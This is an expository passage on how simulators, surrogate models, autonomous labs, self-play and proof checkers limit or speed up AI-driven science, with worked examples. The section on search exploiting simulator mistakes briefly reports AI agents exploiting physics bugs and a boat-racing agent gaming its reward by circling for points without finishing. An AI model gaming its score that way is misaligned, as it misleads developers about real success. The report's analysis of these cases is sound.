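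The band gap calculated for copper sulfide can depend heavily on details of its atomic structure. Großmann and colleagues calculated that copper sulfide with perfectly arranged atoms has no band gap, although experiments give about 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Real samples contain disorder and don't have exactly two copper atoms for every sulfur atom. In earlier calculations, moving the atoms slightly away from their ideal positions opened a small gap. Predicting the band gap of a real sample would require first measuring where its atoms are, which could be harder than measuring the band gap.

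Sometimes a good measurement of the starting state is still not enough. In a **chaotic** system, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every d days, then after t days an initial error e₀ has grown to:

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error, E, gives the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast remains useful:

T = d × log₂(E/e₀)

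Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 °C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches 3.2 °C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for 10 days. Halving the initial error adds only two days. To make the forecast useful for 20 days, meteorologists would have to cut the initial error by a factor of 32, to about 0.003 °C.

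Forecast errors grow faster in the real atmosphere than this formula predicts, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much more quickly and then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

Chaos matters less when people only need an average. Nobody can predict where each eddy behind a wing will be in a minute, but an engineer usually wants the average drag, which may be quite predictable. Similarly, climate scientists can estimate how much warmer an average summer will become without forecasting the weather on a particular day.

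### Training a surrogate model

To train a surrogate model, researchers first collect examples of inputs and results from a simulator or from measurements. They adjust the model until its predictions match most of the examples, then test it on others they had set aside. For instance, Carvalho and colleagues trained their network on five different random splits of their materials, setting aside about a fifth each time.

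This kind of test shows how well the model handles new examples similar to those it was trained on, but much less about how it handles unfamiliar cases. Before training, Carvalho and colleagues removed materials with unusually large DFT errors. They warn that the network may therefore be unreliable for materials with wide band gaps, such as magnesium oxide and calcium oxide, where DFT makes some of its biggest errors.

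The errors that a surrogate inherits from a simulator don't show up when developers test it against that simulator. *High-Throughput GW Calculations via Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that learns to reproduce GW results. For one form of boron nitride, the model predicted a band gap of 3.686 eV, within about 0.03 eV of the GW value of 3.718 eV. But GW itself typically misses the measured value by about 0.3 eV, so the close agreement mainly shows that the surrogate is a good copy of GW. When a developer reports that a surrogate is 99% accurate, the forecaster should find out whether it was compared with another program or with the real system.

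### AI weather forecasting

Weather forecasting shows what surrogate models can achieve with enough data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has built an hourly record of the world's past weather by combining a physics-based simulator with decades of observations from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. Developers train neural networks on this record to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next six hours. To forecast ten days ahead, a network makes 40 such predictions in a row, each starting from the last. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of this record, or about 57,000 six-hour steps.

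ECMWF has run a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system since February 2025. At launch, ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than the physics-based system on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025, the US National Weather Service introduced a learned global model that needs about 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional equivalent. The first version predicted the paths of tropical storms better than the conventional model did, but predicted their strength less well.

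Very strong storms are rare, so the models have few examples to learn from. To test how much this matters, Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago and his colleagues removed all the strongest hurricanes from a model's training data. When given the early stages of such a hurricane, the model consistently predicted a weaker storm. It did better if the training data still included strong storms from another part of the world. A physics-based simulator has less trouble with unprecedented storms because the equations of fluid motion still apply to them.

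These models produce forecasts with much less computing, but they still depend on measurements. Every forecast starts from the latest observations, which a conventional system has to combine into an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere. Forecasters can also check their predictions every day against new observations from all over the world, an advantage that most other fields lack. Someone using a surrogate to design a new alloy may be able to check predictions only a few times a year.

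### How search exploits a simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate for ordinary designs can still have a large simulation-to-reality gap when people use it to search for the best design, because the search tends to pick designs that the simulator overrates.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems surprising their developers. In one, researchers trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The simulator let players push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use it. Neither trick would work with real boxes and walls.

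In another case, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside this learned simulator. The player found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and even made fireballs disappear as they formed. Moving this way doesn't have these effects in the real game. They explained that such a strategy looks good in the learned model but fails in the actual game, usually because it leads to situations unlike those in the training data.

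People can confuse this problem with a badly chosen score. Dharna and colleagues also describe a boat-racing game in which an AI player learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the race. The game worked properly, but the developers had rewarded points when they wanted the player to win. A better simulator would have helped in the Doom case but not in this one.

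Even small, random errors cause trouble when the search is large enough. Suppose the true quality of a set of designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds a random error of the same size to each score. If engineers pick the design with the highest score, on average only half of its apparent advantage is real:

| Designs tried | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
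|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The larger search still finds a better design, but it also widens the gap between predicted and real performance from 2.3 to 3.4. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A serious bug in the simulator can make the result much worse, because a single faulty design may outscore every good one, and the entire predicted gain then disappears in the first real test.

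Engineers can reduce the risk by testing a few designs early in the search and using the results to correct the simulator. They can also run the best designs through a second simulator built on different assumptions. Forecasters should be wary of any large improvement that exists only in the simulator used to find it, especially if the design is unlike anything built before.

### Screening compared with replacing the final test

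A simulator that isn't good enough to replace an experiment may still greatly reduce the number of experiments people need. Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate materials, of which 100 would work. Its simulator passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It therefore passes 80 good materials and 495 bad ones, which leaves the company 575 to test instead of 10,000.

This is an excellent result for screening, because the laboratory has 17 times fewer materials to test and the share that work rises from 1% to 14%. But if the company skipped the laboratory and sold whatever the simulator passed, 86% of its products would fail. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but laboratory tests remove the materials it wrongly passed.

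Screening also loses some good candidates. Carvalho and colleagues looked at 73 materials with measured band gaps between 1.0 and 1.5 eV, which is close to ideal for a simple solar cell. Their corrected calculations put only 31 of the 73 in that range, so a company that kept only those would have discarded more than half of the suitable materials. Accepting a wider range of calculated band gaps would keep more of them, but would also leave more unsuitable materials to test. Losing half of the suitable materials hardly matters if there are thousands, but if there are only two, screening could reject both.

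Google DeepMind's GNoME, a learned model used to find stable crystals, shows how much experimental work can remain after a simulation. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, reports that GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. He estimates that this was equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress, but says that people must still make and test the most promising materials. A laboratory that made ten a day would need 104 years to make all 380,000. Even a stable material may be useless in a battery or a solar cell.

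Hassabis hopes for a similar division of labour in biology, with a simulated cell doing most of the exploration and the laboratory confirming the results. This could save a lot of time if the exploratory experiments are slow and depend on one another, but it would save much less if the final confirmation takes most of the time.

A simulator can replace the final test as well only if it passes all five questions and its remaining errors are small compared with the margin for error in the decision. It also matters how serious a mistake would be. A games company can release a new level after testing it only on a computer, because it can correct any problems the next day. If a mistake could injure people or waste a billion dollars, even engineers who trust their simulator will usually want at least one physical test. When calculating the speed-up, the forecaster should therefore remove only the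 experiments that the simulator replaces, and keep the full latency of the rest.

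## How much faster the experiments themselves can be made

When a simulator can't replace an experiment, researchers may still be able to get the result sooner, or reach their goal with fewer experiments. A simple formula shows where they can save time:

Experimental time = number of rounds × time per round

A round is a group of experiments that run together, and researchers need its results before they can plan the next one. The time per round includes planning and preparation as well as the experiment itself. There are five main ways to reduce the total:

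| Way to save time | What it reduces | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten each round | Time per round | How long the reaction or growth takes |
| Choose experiments better | Number of rounds | Noisy or unpredictable results |
| Run more experiments at once | Number of rounds | Equipment, materials and serial dependence |
| Combine several tests in one | Number of experiments | Tests that interfere with one another |
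| Measure an earlier signal | Time per round | Signals that mislead |

### Shorter rounds and more parallel work

Suppose a culture needs 20 hours to grow, and a technician needs 4 hours to prepare and measure it. A robot that did the technician's work instantly would make each round of the experiment only 1.2 times faster. But if cultures also wait six days for the technician to be free, each round takes a week, and the same robot would make it more than eight times faster by also eliminating the wait.

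Researchers can sometimes speed up the physical process too. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) made crystals by melting metals together with an electric arc. Each sample needed only three to five melts of up to 30 seconds each, whereas a common alternative requires repeated grinding and firing. But this limited them to materials that suit arc melting. They also kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and in two of these the atoms still hadn't settled into the predicted pattern.

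Laboratories can run more experiments at once without making each one faster, but they need space, equipment and materials to do so. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells in tiny wells, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Few laboratories come close to this capacity. But Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the cost of an experiment can fall a long way, as the cost of sequencing a human genome did.

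### Combined tests and earlier signals

Suppose a chemist wants to know whether each of three ingredients raises the yield of a reaction. Testing them one at a time, with four repeats to average out the noise, takes 16 runs, four with none of the ingredients and four with each one alone. The chemist could instead run each of the eight possible combinations once. Each ingredient is present in four of these runs and absent from the other four, so every comparison is still four against four, with half as many runs. Comparing averages can be misleading if one ingredient works only alongside another.

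Biologists sometimes grow thousands of genetically different cells in one dish. A short piece of DNA identifies each type, so the biologists can see which types multiplied. This saves a lot of equipment, but the cells may affect one another in ways they wouldn't if they grew separately.

Measuring an earlier signal of the outcome can save even more time. An engineer who wants a battery to last ten years can measure how much capacity it loses in its first month and extrapolate. But if a different kind of damage begins in the fifth year, the estimate will be wrong, and the engineer may not find out until then. Misleading signals are common in biology. For example, Du's *The Scientist and the Simulator* states that over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials.

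### Choosing the next experiment with Bayesian optimisation

**Bayesian optimisation** is a method for choosing experiments when each one is slow or expensive. After a few initial experiments, it repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model to the results so far. For each untried option, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty.
2. Score each option in a way that rewards both a good prediction and a large uncertainty.
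3. Run the experiment with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and update the model.

One common way to calculate the score is:

Score = μ + κσ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ is the uncertainty, and κ is a number that sets how much the search favours unfamiliar options. Suppose a chemist is looking for the temperature that gives the highest yield, and sets κ to 2. The numbers here are invented:

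| Temperature | Predicted yield (%) | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 56 | 4 | 64 |
| 60 °C | 60 | 6 | 72 |
| 75 °C | 63 | 2 | 67 |
| 100 °C | 50 | 9 | 68 |

The chemist tries 60 °C next. The model predicts a higher yield at 75 °C, but that prediction is already fairly certain, so the actual yield is less likely to be much higher than predicted.

Suppose the measured yield at 60 °C is 71%, with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points. The update takes a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement, where each weight is 1 divided by the square of the uncertainty. The measurement is half as uncertain as the prediction, so it gets four times the weight:

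New estimate = (1 × 60 + 4 × 71) / 5 = 68.8%

The uncertainty at 60 °C falls from 6 points to 2.7. The model assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, so its predictions for 55 °C and 65 °C rise as well, and the chemist calculates new scores.

This works best when there are only a few settings and the results change smoothly as the settings change. It is less useful when there are dozens of settings, because a few experiments can't cover so many combinations, or when a tiny change can ruin the result. It also searches only among the options people give it, so it can't suggest an ingredient that isn't on the list.

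### What researchers gain and lose by working in batches

Suppose a search needs 100 trials, each lasting one day. A laboratory could run them one at a time or in batches of ten. With better choices, it might need only four batches:

| Plan | Trials | Days | Speed-up of the experimental stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100 | 100 | – |
| Ten batches of ten | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| Four better-chosen batches of ten | 40 | 4 | 25 times |

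Parallel equipment contributes a factor of 10 to the final 25-fold speed-up, and better choice of trials contributes a factor of 2.5. If a laboratory already runs ten trials at a time, an AI system that chooses better makes it 2.5 times faster. The factor of 2.5 assumes that 40 well-chosen trials lead to as good a result as 100 ordinary ones.

The second plan may not match the first either, because researchers have to choose all ten trials in a batch before seeing any results. If they pick the ten trials with the highest scores, those trials may be almost identical. They can instead choose the first trial, pretend that it gave the predicted result, update the model and then choose the second. This spreads the trials out, but a pretended result adds no new information.

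In some simple cases, the loss from batching experiments can be calculated exactly. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses that kills a bacterium, and each test takes a day. If the biologist tests one dose a day, always the middle of the remaining range, each test rules out half of that range, and the search takes ten days because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Testing ten doses a day divides the remaining range into 11 parts, so three days are enough because 11³ is 1,331. Ten times as much equipment makes this search only 3.3 times faster, and the biologist runs 30 tests instead of 10. When the result of one trial gives no information about the others, batching loses nothing, and the search becomes ten times faster. Most research falls between these two cases.

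The robotic chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in 8 days used Bayesian optimisation in batches of 16, so it took about 43 rounds. Its estimated speed-up of around 40 times assumes that a chemist would have run all 688 experiments by hand, but a chemist who chose experiments well might have needed fewer.

Other claims have weaker support. In *The scientific sprint*, the head of Lila Sciences, which builds automated laboratories, told Brodsky that the company had found new catalysts for making hydrogen in four months, and that experts had estimated this would take a decade by conventional methods. Such estimates are hard to check because nobody also does the work the slower way for comparison.

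### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory lets scientists send instructions over the internet for robots to carry out. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. This method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and other chemicals. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

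The system tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another team reported in 2025. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

Reactions usually took 20 hours, so six rounds needed at least five days of reaction time, less than 3% of the six months. The rest of the time included running as many as 146 plates in a round, buying new ingredients and improving the materials. A laboratory with more equipment and quicker preparation could therefore finish much sooner without speeding up the reactions.

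The comparison with $698 shows that the mixture was cheaper, but not how much time GPT-5 saved. Measuring that would require a team of people, or a simpler program, to do the same search with the same robots and materials. After the third round, staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that reported the $698 result. Performance then jumped, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributed because they were all made at the same time.

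At first, repeats of the same mixture could vary by more than 40%. Staff changed some of the solutions to help the robots dispense them accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. The error in an average is the variation divided by the square root of the number of repeats, so with four repeats the error fell from about 20% to 8.5%. Without these changes, reaching 8.5% would have taken about 22 repeats of each mixture, more than five times as many reactions.

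The experiment also shows that a quick test can mislead. The robots did most of the screening in tiny wells, but the cost comparison used tubes, which probably let more oxygen reach the reaction. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest output in the smallest wells. The mixture with the highest output there cost $466 a gram in tubes. The measurements in the wells were noisy, but a laboratory that kept only the best performer in the wells could have missed the cheapest mixture.

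Unlike ordinary Bayesian optimisation, GPT-5 could also suggest ingredients that weren't on the original list. It suggested more than 20, and several ended up in the best mixtures. People still wrote the robots' instructions, bought the ingredients and loaded the machines, so the process was not fully automated. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made enough of six of them to see in a standard test.

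### GNoME's predicted crystals and A-Lab's attempt to make new ones

GNoME, Google DeepMind's model for finding stable crystals, also learned over six rounds, but all of its trials were calculations. In each round, GNoME picked promising crystals, density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked them, and the results became training data for the next round (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). When GNoME worked from a proposed crystal structure, the share of its picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

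A crystal counts as stable here if no combination of competing materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, so it can't show whether anyone can make the material in a furnace. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of the predicted structures matched crystals that other researchers had made independently. These matches confirm some of the predictions, but they don't give a success rate, because the database of synthesized crystals they used leaves out failed attempts.

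Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built A-Lab to speed up physical experiments. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. They took the list from the Materials Project, a public database, and checked it against Google DeepMind's predictions. Models trained on published recipes proposed the first recipes for each compound. If these failed, another program used the results to choose new ones.

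A-Lab tried about 350 recipes in 17 days, or 21 a day. It identified which pairs of ingredients react and what they form, so it could skip recipes that would lead to the same intermediate products. This sometimes cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%. But A-Lab held its samples at high temperature for only four hours, and slow reactions contributed to 11 of its 17 failures. People obtained two more of the compounds by regrinding some of the failed samples and heating them to higher temperatures.

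The team first reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned this in public, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full analysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. The researchers thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The calculations had given each element its own positions, which made these compounds look new. The researchers also found that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable, and that mixtures of known compounds often explained the measurements better.

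A quick search could have shown that the claimed compounds might not be new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that took seconds to find close matches in an existing crystal database for all 43 of them (the 41 plus two that people had helped to make). Researchers can use a close match to decide where to look more carefully, though it doesn't prove that two materials are the same.

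Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he provided more data and maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray measurements better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team issued a formal correction in January 2026, according to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University magazine. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They analysed the other 40 successes by hand, confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 out of 57.

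Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues count partly disordered versions of the predicted compounds as successes, while Leeman and colleagues regard many of these as known materials. For forecasting, it matters that the figure of 21 recipes a day counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the original paper.

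Di Gianluca and colleagues used a stricter standard when they tried to make 34 compounds from three public databases, none of which was GNoME's. Only eight formed an ordered crystal with the intended composition, and two of those had a different structure from the one predicted to be most stable. Three of the eight turned out to be already known.

But all eight compounds that formed were among the eleven, out of 34, that passed three checks: a low predicted risk of disorder, a calculated energy below that of competing materials, and no sign that the structure would distort by itself. Making only those eleven would have cut the number of experiments by two thirds without losing a success. This probably overstates the benefit, because Di Gianluca and colleagues worked out the combination of checks from the same 34 results. If the combination holds up on new compounds, it will save far more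 laboratory time than a faster robot that makes every candidate.

### Advice compared with automation

AI can advise a person at the bench or design experiments for robots to carry out. Evidence about one is little help in judging the other, because a person who gets good advice still has to run the experiment.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested advice from mid-2025 language models in a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom worked without the models. On the main laboratory outcome, 5.2% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only about four or five people succeeded in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In a separate estimate, success on a typical task was higher with language models, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. The trial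 also doesn't show how much newer models would help, or how much experienced scientists would gain.

Automation removes much of the need for manual skill, but people still have to deal with the unexpected. According to Scientific American, when a rack jams or a sample spills in A-Lab at night, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert and may have to fix the problem from bed. Advice that helped the student diagnose faults faster would shorten each stoppage, but better advice about which material to make next would save no time until the robots were running again.

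## Games and mathematics, where the whole task can run in a computer

A program that applies the rules of chess passes all five tests for a simulator, and every other part of learning the game can also run in a computer. So how quickly a program learns to play chess well depends on its hardware and learning method. Mathematics is similar when a program can check the answers. But some games are much slower to learn than chess, and in a few of them more computing doesn't solve the problem.

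### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. It used **self-play**, which means that the program plays both sides and learns from the results. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle with five steps:

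1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value, v, that estimates the final result. At the start, its weights are random.
2. Before each move, a search tries 800 lines of play. It uses the rules to work out each new position, and favours moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. The share of tries that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities.
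3. The program chooses moves this way for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z, and its move probabilities closer to those from the search.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, step 4 reduces this error:

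Error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here p is the network's probability for a move, π is the probability from the search, and the sum covers all the moves. Suppose the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player then lost. The first part of the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, but it would have been 0.04 if the network had predicted −0.8. For the second part, suppose the network gives each of two moves 50%, while the search gives them 90% and 10%. This part is 0.69, and it falls to 0.33 if the network learns to match the search. The search looks further ahead than the network alone, so its choices are usually better and the network can learn from them.

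| Game | Training time | Games played | Equivalent human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 5,000 years |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 2,700 years |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 2,400 years |

The last column is based on two people playing one-hour games day and night. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI processors and trained the network on another 64.

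Most of this speed came from playing many games at once. In chess, the search took 40 milliseconds a move, so a game of 80 moves (40 for each side) lasted about three seconds, roughly 1,100 times faster than the hour-long human game. AlphaZero completed 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, so about 4,300 games must have been under way at any moment. Together, the shorter games and parallel play made AlphaZero's practice nearly five million times faster than practice by two people at one board.

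AlphaZero's 44 million practice games covered very little of chess. At 80 moves each, they contain at most 3.5 billion positions, while *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the number of possible positions as about 10⁴⁷. Even with an exact simulator, AlphaZero couldn't try every position, so its network had to learn patterns that also applied to positions it had never seen.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer chess championship. In their first match, each program had one minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe the final evaluation in *AlphaZero*. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. The final version trained on Go for 13 days, compared with 34 hours for the earlier one, so claims about how quickly AlphaZero learned depend on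 the version.

### Dota 2 and Gran Turismo, where practice takes longer

Dota 2 is an online battle game between two teams of five. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system, OpenAI Five, to play it. The system makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, compared with 80 moves in chess. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) put its total practice at about 45,000 years of play, or 250 years for each day of training.

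The team ran the games at about half their normal speed because its computers could then handle slightly more than twice as many at once. A 45-minute game took an hour and a half, but the total practice per day went up. This was a good trade because the network learned from all the games together.

The simulator also kept changing, because the game's publisher released new versions and the team changed its own code. Restarting training each time would have taken too long, so the engineers found ways to transfer what the network had learned, and did so more than 20 times. The last game update came eight days before the match against the champions.

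OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota, with 17 of the 117 characters and without some items. OpenAI also trained it for several weeks with up to 25 characters, but that version reached only about the top 5% of players and wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. When OpenAI let the public play against the system, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, if the 3,140 games that people abandoned are counted as wins. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

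The racing game Gran Turismo Sport was slower still, because its simulator ran only in real time, so a simulated lap took as long as a real one. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) confirms that the team couldn't change the game's speed when it trained its driver, GT Sophy. To gain time, the team ran copies of the game on 10 PlayStation consoles, with 20 cars on each. Ten days of training gave GT Sophy about five and a half years of driving. AIwire (2022) quotes the researchers as saying they typically used 10 to 20 consoles.

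GT Sophy could complete a lap after an hour of training and was close to the top 10% of human players after a day. It needed another eight to ten days to cut the last few seconds from its lap times and consistently drive faster than the best humans, so becoming the best took about ten times as long as becoming good. On one track, its best lap took 114.071 seconds, compared with a human record of 114.181.

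A simulator can save time even if it runs no faster than the real system. Engineers could run 200 simulated cars from the first day without paying for crashes, whereas 200 real cars would have needed tracks, mechanics and replacement parts.

### Why self-play isn't enough in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and they usually need allies. The rules are exact, and a computer can apply them quickly. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called DORA, trained by self-play on a version of the game in which players can't talk to each other. DORA became superhuman at a two-player variant, but its success in the seven-player game depended on who else was playing. A program based on human games did extremely badly when the other six players were copies of DORA, and a single copy of DORA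 struggled when the other six were programs based on human games.

Self-play can settle on habits that work well among copies of the same program, but nothing in the rules of Diplomacy makes those habits match people's. Similarly, driving on the left or the right works if everyone does the same, but a driver who has practised only on the left will have trouble in a country that drives on the right.

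More computing doesn't necessarily lead to better play. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. They add that there is no such guarantee for games involving cooperation, even with unlimited computing.

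Their own program, Cicero, learned from human games as well as from self-play. The team at Meta obtained 125,261 games that people had played online, about 40,000 of which included conversations, with nearly 13 million messages in total. During self-play, training penalised Cicero for moving too far from human behaviour. In simplified form, the program tried to maximise:

Expected result − λ × difference from human play

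If λ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and if λ is very large, the program just imitates people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that earlier research had found such a penalty could make a program play much better than an imitator while predicting human moves at least as well. In 40 games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

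People had to play those 125,261 games at human speed before Cicero could learn from them. Negotiation and teaching may be more like Diplomacy than chess, even when they take place entirely online, because their results depend on how people respond. But self-play can still produce a good partner for people. OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself, and OpenAI was surprised by how well it cooperated with human teammates.

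### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five each practised one game for a long time before being tested on it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests general-purpose AI models on small games. The games, all of which people can solve, come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and goal as it plays.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's latest model had scored 62.7% on its Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages the information it receives. The model scored 99.9% with a different harness, whose context-management features OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as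 the score to compare with other models'.

This is very fast progress on a task that a computer can run and score by itself. Developers can create similar games and let a model practise on them as often as they like, though the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from this practice. The difference between the two September scores shows that changing the software around a model can greatly affect its score, and engineers can test such changes without physical experiments.

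### Robots that practise in simulation

Robots trained in a simulator face the simulation-to-reality gap when they start work in the real world. Engineers can reduce it by making the training more varied or by using real measurements to correct the simulator.

OpenAI trained a robotic hand's controller to turn a block to show a chosen face. The training took place entirely in simulation, with the same software that OpenAI used for Dota. The simulator randomly varied properties such as friction and the block's size, so the controller couldn't rely on any one set of values. In tests on the physical hand, this controller managed a median of 13 successful turns in a row, while one trained without random variation managed none. But the variation increased the practice needed from about three simulated years to about 100, so OpenAI spent more on computing to avoid collecting real training data.

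In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that they had used real measurements to train a racing drone called Swift. Swift first learned to fly through a course of seven gates in simulation, which took less than an hour on a desktop computer. The simulator didn't fully capture the forces on a drone at high speed or the errors in Swift's estimates of its own position. So the researchers flew Swift around the real course, compared its actual motion with the simulator's predictions, added the differences to the simulator, and trained the controller further. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three champion pilots.

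The corrections needed little real flight data, but they described only one type of drone on one course. Swift also relied on its surroundings looking much as they had when the researchers collected the data, so a change in lighting could have made it fail. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, which shows that such systems can also win outside their developers' laboratory.

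Table tennis has been harder, because the opponent decides how the ball will arrive. To train a robot it described in 2024, Google DeepMind recorded real balls with cameras and used them as starting points for simulated practice. The robot then played against people, and the developers added the balls it faced to the simulator for the next round of training. The robot won 13 of 29 matches: all of those against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players, and none against advanced players.

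In all three projects, the physical skill transferred well enough to be useful. But they needed different amounts of real training data, from none for the hand to repeated games with people, played at human speed, for the table-tennis robot. A forecaster should therefore ask how many times engineers will have to return to the real machine, because the simulated practice between those visits may take only hours.

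### Mathematics as a closed loop

In mathematics, an AI system can propose a proof or an example, have a program check it and try again, all without a physical experiment.

For proofs, the system can use Lean, a formal language with its own checking program. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, Lean reports where the problem is, so the system can try to correct that part.

A proof checker such as Lean confirms only the formal statement it is given. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If someone mistakenly writes "some even number" in the formal version, then 4 = 2 + 2 is a complete proof, and Lean will accept it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant.

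For some problems, a program can test an answer directly, without a formal proof. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. DeBardeleben notes that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method for such grids, from 1969, needs 49. Anyone can confirm the new method by working through the algebra.

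### The degree-diameter records

The **degree-diameter problem** asks for the largest possible network with a limited number of links at each point (the degree) and a limited number of steps between any two points (the diameter). Suppose each point may have three links, and it must be possible to get from any point to any other in two steps. The starting point has three neighbours, and each of these can lead to two new points, so the network can have at most:

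1 + 3 + (3 × 2) = 10 points

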